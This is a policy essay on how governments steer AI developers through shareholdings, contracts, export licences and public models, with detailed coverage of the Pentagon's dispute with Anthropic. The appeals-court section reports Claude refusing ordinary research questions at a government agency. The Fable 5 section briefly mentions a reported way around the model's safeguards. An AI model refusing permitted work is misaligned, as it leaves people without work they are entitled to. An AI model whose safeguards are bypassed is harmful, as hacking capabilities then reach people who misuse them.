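The Journal counted 43 federal deals for shares or warrants since the start of Trump's second term, together worth about $30 billion. At least 16 involve metals and minerals, 14 involve chips and nine involve quantum computing. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, from December 2026, cites a count of 41 companies by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato's Tad DeHaven told CBS News that Congress had not approved the administration's portfolio, though it had authorised the 2008 bank rescues.

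No frontier developer is known to have given the US government a stake. When asked about shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Foreign states already own small parts of both companies through investment funds that bought shares like any other investor. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. Kalash reports that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a domestic developer that receives public support.

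### Golden shares

The US government obtained a golden share in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share pays nothing, but it lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh or transferring jobs abroad. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary threatened to use the veto. Because the company dropped the plan before any veto was issued, the government never had to publish a formal decision that someone could challenge.

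China has used golden shares to supervise technology firms. State-backed investors took 1 per cent of a Weibo subsidiary in 2020 and 1 per cent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary in 2021, and could appoint a director at each. In 2023 a state fund bought a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. ByteDance also makes Doubao, one of China's most popular AI chatbots, so the state has a board seat at a subsidiary of a major AI developer. The state uses these stakes mainly to control online content, and there is no public record of officials using one to delay a dangerous model.

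A government could hold a golden share in an AI developer that lets it veto publishing a model's parameters or selling them abroad. This would cost far less than buying the company. But officials can veto only what they know about, so the share would need to come with access to the developer's test results. Outsiders would also have trouble judging whether officials were using the veto for safety or for political ends.

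### OpenAI's proposal

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund among a set of ideas the company called "early and exploratory". The fund would invest in a range of long-term assets and give citizens a share of the returns. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI might donate some of its own shares to start the fund.

In July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. The stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026). Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). There was no sign that the others had agreed (Universal Asset Owners,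 *The State Buys In*), and Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

Although $42.6 billion is a large gift, it is a small sum for a national income scheme. Divided among about 340 million Americans, it would be a single payment of $125 each. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 5 per cent of their value every year, each person would receive about $6 annually. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, the annual payment would be about $9.

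The 5 per cent stake would also bring little control, because OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the whole board. The shareholder could not choose any directors unless OpenAI changed its rules.

OpenAI offered the government a stake in the company while the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the stake would give the government a financial interest in such decisions. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked more like a "political move" to win favour than a way to share wealth. Axios expects that a deal would need an act of Congress.

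### Sanders's plan for half the industry

US Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to receive both income and voting rights from shares in AI companies. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make each large AI company issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

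The tax applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI, which the bill defines to include data centres, the chips inside them, advanced robots and AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Most of the fund would therefore come from companies other than the leading model developers. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. When he introduced the bill in June, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic were together worth about $0.9 trillion, or 13 per cent of his estimate.

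Seven commissioners would vote the shares. The president would nominate them from lists that congressional leaders draw up, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors they placed on company boards could pursue those goals even at the shareholders' expense, and the bill would protect them from lawsuits for doing so.

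With half the votes, the commission could block a proposal that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. It could stop a merger, for example, but would need at least one private shareholder's support to replace the whole board. The fund would receive half of every class of share, apparently including the special shares that control Anthropic.

The bill would make it more expensive for AI companies to raise money. Whenever a company sold new shares or gave them to staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. If investors paid a fair price for $10 billion of new shares, the fund would gain about $5 billion and the existing private owners would lose the same amount. This would be a heavy charge on companies that depend on outside capital to train their next models.

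The sales threshold might also lead start-ups to hold back growth or build abroad, because the owners of a start-up worth $4 billion would lose $2 billion when its sales passed $200 million. Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that AI companies would move overseas. The bill tries to stop existing companies from doing so by still treating a relocated company as American if its owners or managers stay largely the same, but it would not cover a new company that foreign investors founded and ran elsewhere.

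Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Even under a Democratic Congress, Trump could veto it. He has expressed interest in public stakes but has not endorsed giving a commission half the votes.

### Whether the public can lose

Senator Bernie Sanders told the Associated Press that "we're not going to lose any money", even if the AI boom ends in a crash. The companies would bear any losses, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. His claim is true in the narrow sense that the government would pay nothing for the shares, so it could not lose money on the purchase. By contrast, after rescuing the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008, Britain recovered about £10 billion less than the £45.5 billion it had paid for shares.

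A crash would still cut the public's income. The fund is supposed to pay out 5 per cent of its average market value each year. On $7 trillion that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 a person. If valuations halved, the payment would halve too. The first year's cheques would use up the whole payout, leaving nothing for the health care, education and housing that Sanders also wants the fund to support.

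Even without a crash, it is doubtful that the fund would receive the $350 billion a year that Sanders promises. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, although he concedes that many AI companies make no profit. Private shareholders own the other half and would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500, an index of America's largest listed firms, paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. If AI companies paid annual dividends worth 1 per cent of their value, the fund would collect a fifth of what Sanders promises.

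| Value of the fund | 5 per cent payout | Per person | Cash from 1 per cent dividends | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 | $70 billion | $206 |
| $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 | $35 billion | $103 |

Many Americans would also lose savings, because their pension funds own shares in Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. If a court ordered compensation for shareholders, the public would end up paying for the shares and could lose money on them.

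Both Sanders and Altman cite the Alaska Permanent Fund as a model. Since 1977 Alaska has put part of its oil income into the fund, which holds more than $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The fund invests in many industries around the world, which limits the damage from a fall in any one of them, while Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies. Alaska bases its withdrawals on the fund's average market value over five years, and Sanders would use the average for a single year. If values halved and stayed at that level for a year, the average would fall by 10 per cent under Alaska's method and by half under Sanders's.

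Even Alaska's payments vary widely. According to the Senate bill, residents received $3,284 each in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. State politicians divide the money between residents and public services, so the payments depend on the state budget as well as investments.

### Anthropic's fund

In October 2026, Anthropic proposed a fund that would give the state neither income nor votes. The company said it would commit 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the price of its November share offering, subject to stockholders' approval. The fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic. The board could add another 2 per cent of the shares for every 50 per cent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline it has yet to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares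 for lobbying or political donations.

The fund might give money to charities or directly to groups of people, including workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic would decide who benefits. Boston 25 News reports that the fund would have no minimum payout and would have to disclose less than a charitable foundation. Foundations must pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while "still holding control and resisting disclosure".

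Defenders of a private fund could answer that it keeps politicians from gaining a financial interest in a company they regulate. But the public has no legal claim on the money, and voters could not replace a future board that gave it away badly or slowly.

### Owner and regulator at once

A state that owns shares in a company it regulates gains or loses money when its rules change the company's value. If a long safety review cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, from $1.25 trillion to $1.125 trillion, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose $6.25 billion on paper, and one with a 50 per cent stake would lose $62.5 billion. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate the nuclear industry, but it owned no shares that could lose value.

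A government that owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would have a reason to favour OpenAI in contracts, investigations and decisions about which models may be released. The US government already has a financial interest in the companies it regulates, because it taxes their profits at 21 per cent. This tax resembles a 21 per cent share without votes, but it applies to every company at the same rate. Equal stakes in all developers would remove most of the favouritism, but the government would still have an interest in keeping the whole industry's value high.

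Nvidia would be a harder case than Intel. According to CBS News, Trump was considering a government stake in Nvidia soon after helping its chief executive, Jensen Huang, return to his job. The government decides which Nvidia chips China may buy, and Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* notes that the government already takes part of the proceeds from some of those sales. As a shareholder, the government would profit from loosening its own export controls. Trump also personally owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, though the White House says independent institutions manage them.

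Kalash proposes that an independent fund hold the shares, rather than a ministry that regulates or buys AI. The shares would carry few or no votes, and any directors would have a narrow financial duty. The company would get no protection from antitrust or liability law, no preference in government contracts and no automatic rescue. Sanders's bill adopts some of these safeguards, including a ban on using the fund to bail out AI companies, but it rejects passive ownership. The ban would not stop a later Congress from paying for a rescue with other money, and Congress would be under pressure to do so if millions of households relied on the fund's payments.

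Norway also limits the size of its holdings. Its sovereign wealth fund, worth about $2 trillion, may own no more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any listed company. The fund invests only abroad, so it seldom owns companies that Norway regulates. The central bank runs the fund and publishes its votes. A 10 per cent cap would allow the Intel stake and OpenAI's 5 per cent but rule out Sanders's plan. An American fund could not invest only abroad and still own shares in the leading AI companies, because those companies are American.

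Even in Norway, the state's investments have influenced its policy. In November 2025, parliament suspended the ethical rules for excluding companies from the country's wealth fund, pending a review of the rules. The finance minister had warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology firms.

### What shares do for safety

A passive stake has almost no direct effect on safety. A government that held OpenAI shares on the same terms as its Intel shares could not inspect a model, read its test results or delay its release. The income could pay for safety research or help people harmed by AI, but a tax could raise money for the same purposes.

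Regular payments could make strict rules less popular. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, roughly halved the state's annual payment to residents to save money during a budget crisis. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising larger cheques. Voters who received a cheque from AI companies might likewise oppose a safety rule that reduced it.

Shares with votes and board seats could do more. Directors can normally see internal documents, so Sanders's commissioners would have people inside each company who could ask how it had tested a model. They could press for a delay and, with half the votes on a board, might be able to block a release. They would still need technical experts to judge the tests, and they would have to weigh safety against their other goals, including the company's solvency.

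Owning half of every large developer would also put the commission in a strong position to reduce racing, since it could ask all of them to slow down together. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete. This rule protects customers from a state-run cartel, though it might also prevent a joint delay for safety testing. A developer eager to release first would have good reason to argue in court that it does.

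## Government control without ownership

A government can steer a private developer without owning shares in it. It can set conditions on what it buys, demand to be served before other customers, exclude the company from government work, require licences for the company's exports, or make a request that the company is afraid to refuse. These powers let officials target one company and act within days, whereas ordinary regulation applies the same rule to every company.

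| Means | Who decides in the US | What review exists | What the company can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The department that is buying | Courts can enforce a contract but rarely make a department buy | Any term, if it is willing to lose the contract |
| Defense Production Act | The president, or a department acting for him | Federal courts, usually after the order takes effect | Little, though probably a demand for a product it does not make |
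| Security designation | The head of a department | Federal courts, which defer heavily on national security | The demand behind the designation, but not the designation itself |
| Export licence | The Department of Commerce | Very limited, mainly constitutional claims | Nothing, unless it stops exporting |
| Informal request | Any official with influence | None, because there is no order to challenge | Everything in law, at the risk of a formal measure later |

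### Contracts and priority orders

A contract is the mildest of these tools, since a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. It becomes more powerful when a large customer puts the same term in every contract. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". Congress never voted on that condition, but every developer that wants to sell to the military has to accept it.

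The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and give them priority. A developer short of chips might have to run the military's requests first and keep commercial customers waiting. Wilful refusal is a crime, but regulations let a company turn down a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply.

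The act also lets the government demand information. According to The Cairo Review, President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order that required developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results and large computing clusters. Because the requirement came from an executive order, President Trump could revoke it without Congress, and he did so in January 2025.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

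US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

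Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The Pentagon maintained that elected governments decide how to use weapons and that no supplier should hold a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends that position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that the military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

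Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

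The government never used the act, so no court has decided whether it could have done so. Its case would have been stronger if it had asked only for the existing military version of Claude without the two contract clauses. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce those clauses and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, so dropping them would have required no engineering. Anthropic could have replied that usage limits were part of its regular terms of sale. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have been harder to defend, because it would have required Anthropic to supply a product it did not make.

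Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. In early March he issued formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

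### Two rulings on one dispute

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude after the military installed it.

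The Pentagon further weakened its case the day after the designation became final, when the official who had written the memorandum emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract, as Mondaq reports. Lin rejected only one of Anthropic's five claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her order also covered eight other agencies that had dropped Anthropic's products, but it left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to MeriTalk.

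On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its fear that Claude might fail during an operation. The majority cited an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would breach its terms (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)).

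Both pieces of evidence are open to dispute. The agency in the first incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei has said that Anthropic never objected to particular military operations. But according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the dispute reached a crisis after the company raised concerns about an operation that media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

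| | California, August | Washington, D.C., September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile motive | Required | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Made no difference to the outcome |
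| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Exclusion from Pentagon work upheld |

Both rulings can stand because they concern separate orders under statutes with different definitions. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California case depended on whether an adversary might compromise a military system. The 2018 act covers the risk that any person might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority counted that as manipulation even though it accepted the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant subversive or deceptive interference, whereas Anthropic stated its restrictions openly.

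The courts agreed less about the facts, reaching different conclusions from the same events about whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's speech or to its refusal to sign. These conclusions may be compatible, because Lin also had to judge the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, which went far beyond what a disagreement over contract terms would require. The September ruling covered only the exclusion from Pentagon work. A contractor may still use Claude for its other business, but not to perform a Pentagon contract to which the exclusion applies.

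The September reading could apply well beyond Anthropic. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a department could describe almost any of those models as manipulated. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, and a department would still have to show a reasonable concern about national security. But a developer deciding whether to add a safeguard now has to consider that the safeguard could be used as evidence against it.

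On 13 October, Anthropic asked either the same three judges or the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In April, the administration had appealed Lin's earlier, temporary order (Axios, 2026, *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling*), but as of late November there was no known appeal against her August judgment.

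### What the exclusion cost

Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports. No court has tested that estimate. The company still raised $81.3 billion in its public offering in November. Anthropic could refuse because most of its customers are private, but a smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have had to give in.

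The dispute also hurt the Pentagon. It was still using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it had completed about two-thirds of the move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google. Competition among developers therefore protected both sides, because the Pentagon could replace Claude and Anthropic could manage without the Pentagon's business. If one company had been far ahead, the government would have had a stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act.

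### Export licences and the suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for all users in response to a licence order from the Commerce Department. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Although the order formally concerned exports, it also led Anthropic to withdraw the model from the American market.

Anthropic said the government had supplied no evidence or details of the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to The Cairo Review. Some facts remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a serious danger or overreacted. The Cairo Review says cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision together, with no settled rule on who had the final say.

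Export law suits this kind of action because it gives officials wide discretion and companies few ways to challenge it. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets companies challenge federal decisions as arbitrary. Anthropic defeated the Pentagon in California partly on the basis of that act. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but its product stays off the market while the case proceeds.

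The government has also used licences to raise money. In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. That December, Trump offered to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, for a 25 per cent share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and export-control law bars fees for licence applications, so both arrangements were open to legal challenge. The companies had little reason to sue, because they wanted the sales. Like a shareholding in Nvidia, these payments give the government a financial reason to loosen its export controls.

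### Voluntary vetting and the White House accord

Much of the government's influence over new models in 2026 did not involve compelling developers. In June, Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary 30-day process in which developers let the government test a model before its release. The tests use classified benchmarks, and the government promises to keep the results confidential. The order expressly rejects statutory approval, so a developer may release a model without going through the process.

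Developers may not feel free to refuse government requests. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects early access and constant consultation before a major launch. OpenAI reportedly delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. When a company complies with a request, it has no order to challenge in court, and the public has no statement of reasons to examine. The requests may still be sensible, because officials with classified intelligence could know of a threat that the developer does not, and a short delay does less harm than a serious cyberattack.

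In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but AP reports that it is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. The accord gives the government no power to stop a release. Its main value may be political, because chief executives will find it awkward to break a public promise they signed beside the president.

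A government can win compliance with favours as well as threats. The administration has reportedly drawn up a list of "national champions", companies that a state singles out for support. If being listed brought contracts, licences or access to electricity, a developer would have a reason to agree to requests it could legally refuse, and a newcomer left off the list would find it harder to compete.

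### Is this soft nationalisation?

In 2024 the AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the US government would gain control of AI developers gradually, without buying them. As models became more important to national security, officials would combine measures such as inspections, limits on customers, government contracts and approval for large training runs. Cheng and Katzke called this soft nationalisation and expected it to meet the government's security needs in nearly every scenario, with full ownership only as a last resort.

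The events of 2026 support much of the prediction. The government tested models before release, restricted who could use one of them and tried to dictate the terms of another's military use, while the developers stayed private. The Cairo Review similarly concludes that soft nationalisation is already under way, and describes a path from reporting requirements to conditional permission and then to close integration with the military.

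However, control did not grow as steadily as the thesis suggests. Mandatory reporting, the natural first step, ended in 2025 when Trump revoked Biden's order. The government then restricted Fable 5 even though developers had no general duty to tell it what they were building. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon ended up with less control over the company than before, because it removed Claude from its systems and lost its influence as a customer. A court also struck down the broadest measures.

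The thesis is also difficult to disprove. Cheng and Katzke list so many measures, from one-off contracts to a ban on research, that almost any dealing between a government and a developer supports it. A more useful test is whether a company can still refuse an important demand and survive. Anthropic did so in February but could not in June, because the Commerce Department had legal power over its exports. By that test, the US government has firmer control over where frontier models may be sold than over how their developers design them.

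### Speed against review

The best argument for these powers is that officials can act quickly. If Fable 5's safeguards had a serious flaw, each day it stayed on the market added risk, and Congress would have needed months to pass a law. Officials can also tailor a measure to one model and lift it when the problem is solved, as they did with Fable 5. A statute written for an earlier generation of models might miss the danger or burden harmless products.

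Courts act much more slowly than the executive branch. The ban came three days after Hegseth's ultimatum, but Lin's final judgment came six months later, although she had temporarily blocked the California designation within a month. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation, citing the risk of interfering with the military during an active conflict. The Pentagon spent those months replacing Claude. Even if Anthropic wins its rehearing, the Pentagon can still decline to buy from it.

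Having several powers also makes it easier for the government to retaliate. Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had to win only once. Other developers watched a competitor lose its military business after a public argument, which gives them a reason to keep their objections private. Their silence would hurt safety, because developers often know more than officials about where their models fail.

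Government control does not necessarily make AI safer. In February the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove limits on dangerous uses of Claude, and in June the Commerce Department acted because it thought Claude's safeguards were too weak. Congress could keep emergency restrictions fast while reducing the danger of abuse. It could require written reasons for each restriction, let a judge with security clearance examine the evidence within days, and make the restriction lapse after a few weeks unless the government justified it again.

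## Publicly built models and public computing power

A government can also leave AI developers in private hands and fund a public option, which may be a model anyone can use or the computing power to train and run models. People then choose between the public option and a private supplier. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, define public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. A country could run them as an online service, through an agency modelled on a national health service, or through library-like organisations that help people use many different models. Unlike a state-run frontier project, a public option can be useful without being the most capable system in the world.

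### How a public model could discipline private developers

A public model gives a private company's customers somewhere else to go. Suppose the private model is worth *v* to a customer, while the public one is worth *v₀* and costs *p₀*. The customer could gain *v₀ − p₀* by using the public model, so the private company has to leave the customer at least as well off. The most it can charge is:

*v − (v₀ − p₀)*

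A town hall might value a private translation service at $30 a month and a public one at $24. If the public service costs $4, it leaves the town hall $20 better off, so the private company can charge no more than $10. A software firm might value a private coding system at $500 and a public one at $30. At the same $4 price, the public system leaves the firm only $26 better off, so the private company can charge up to $474. A public model therefore limits private prices where it is nearly as good as the private one, but has little effect where it is far behind.

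Customers also need to be able to switch at low cost. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reports that leaving a cloud provider can involve rewriting applications, moving large datasets, replacing monitoring services and retraining staff. The public service needs enough chips for everyone who wants to switch, and it has to improve on what customers can already get, since developers compete on price and some publish open-weight models that are free to download. No private developer is known to have cut its prices because of a public model.

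Public provision can also serve as a benchmark. In the 1930s the US government's Tennessee Valley Authority sold electricity partly as a "yardstick" for private companies' rates. The companies objected that the comparison was unfair because the agency had cheap federal capital and paid no federal income tax. A public AI service that gets its computing power free would invite the same complaint. A benchmark for openness is easier to defend, because once a public team has documented its training data, a private developer will find it harder to claim that it can't be done.

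The third benefit is expertise. Vincent and colleagues argue that governments learn things by building AI that they cannot learn by only regulating it, and that this knowledge would make them better regulators.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data, code and methods as well as the parameters, and a charter of principles meant to guide the model's behaviour. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team left out material with restrictive licences and material from websites that had asked not to be used for training, even if it was collected before they asked.

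*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) traces the project to the launch of Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer with about 11,000 Nvidia chips. The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, started in December 2023 with more than 10 million chip-hours on Alps (a chip-hour is one chip running for an hour) and a grant of 20 million Swiss francs. The grant covers 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*.

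Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that training the larger model took about three months and over 6 million chip-hours, using up to 4,096 chips at a time. According to *Apertus* (2025), the training used 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. This is about two-thirds of the level at which Sanders's bill would start to count a model.

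Other scientists also use Alps, and the project interfered with their work. Coles and colleagues describe how preparing the training data slowed the shared storage system. When the project's researchers contacted websites in bulk to check the sites' current preferences, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, unrelated research would have lost access to outside services.

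Users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, according to Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but the project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents, which keeps migration files away from commercial providers. The supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) reports that the Basel news site Bajour uses a tool based on Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Singapore has adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages.

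Opinions of Apertus's quality differ. The Swiss firm Artificialy told Swissinfo that it often prefers Apertus for translation, but it has a commercial interest. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that Artificialy built Ticino's version. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions but has not used it for clients. It found version 1.5, released in July 2026, more useful than the first but still worse than commercial models at keeping its answers to what the sources support. In the developers' own tests, the original 70-billion-parameter model scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

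Some of that gap comes from openness. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that a fully open project has to do without some data, which hurts the model's performance. Apertus shows that a developer can document all its training data, but a private company can reply that doing so would make its product worse.

### Public computing power in America, Europe and India

Other governments mostly provide computing power and let researchers or companies build the models. The US National AI Research Resource, led by the National Science Foundation, began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives academics access to government supercomputers and to computing credits, data and models that companies donate. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. In 2025 the foundation instead offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. OpenAI, Anthropic,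 Microsoft and Nvidia were among the pilot's partners, so researchers who want to study these companies critically may depend partly on the companies' donations.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, preferably hosted by the University of California. Under the law, a group of experts is to produce a plan by January 2027, but even the planning depends on funding in a later state budget.

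By October 2025 the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that also help start-ups and researchers to train models. One of them uses JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The EU also wants four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, under European-led consortia, and in 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for them. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion, so the fund is roughly enough to build four or five. The gigafactories would also be expensive to run, since European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity.

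India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The government subsidises the use of AI chips owned by private data centres. By late 2025 the scheme offered some 38,000 chips at about 65 rupees an hour each, less than a dollar. The start-up Sarvam AI received 4,096 of them for six months to train models for Indian languages, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe the models' use in health and education. Kalash reports that the government may want a small stake in Sarvam, which would give it a financial interest in one of the companies competing for its subsidised chips.

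OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, or about $137 million a day. At that rate, it would quickly spend the equivalent of each of these public budgets.

| Programme | Public commitment | Time OpenAI would take to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | 20 million francs and 10 million chip-hours | About 10 hours, if a chip-hour costs $3 |
| US research resource, as recommended | $2.6 billion over six years | 19 days |
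| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion over five years | 9 days |
| EU gigafactory fund | €20 billion, meant to attract private money too | Between five and six months |

Woodward and Rogoyski report that xAI's Colossus 2 site has about 550,000 chips, more than five European gigafactories would have combined. In about 11 hours, the site could supply as many chip-hours as it took to train the larger Apertus model, even without accounting for its chips being newer.

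### Whether a public model has to reach the frontier

Critics of public AI usually object that it will always be too small and too late. Vincent and colleagues concede that a public model risks irrelevance if it can't compete with private ones. An Artificialy engineer estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

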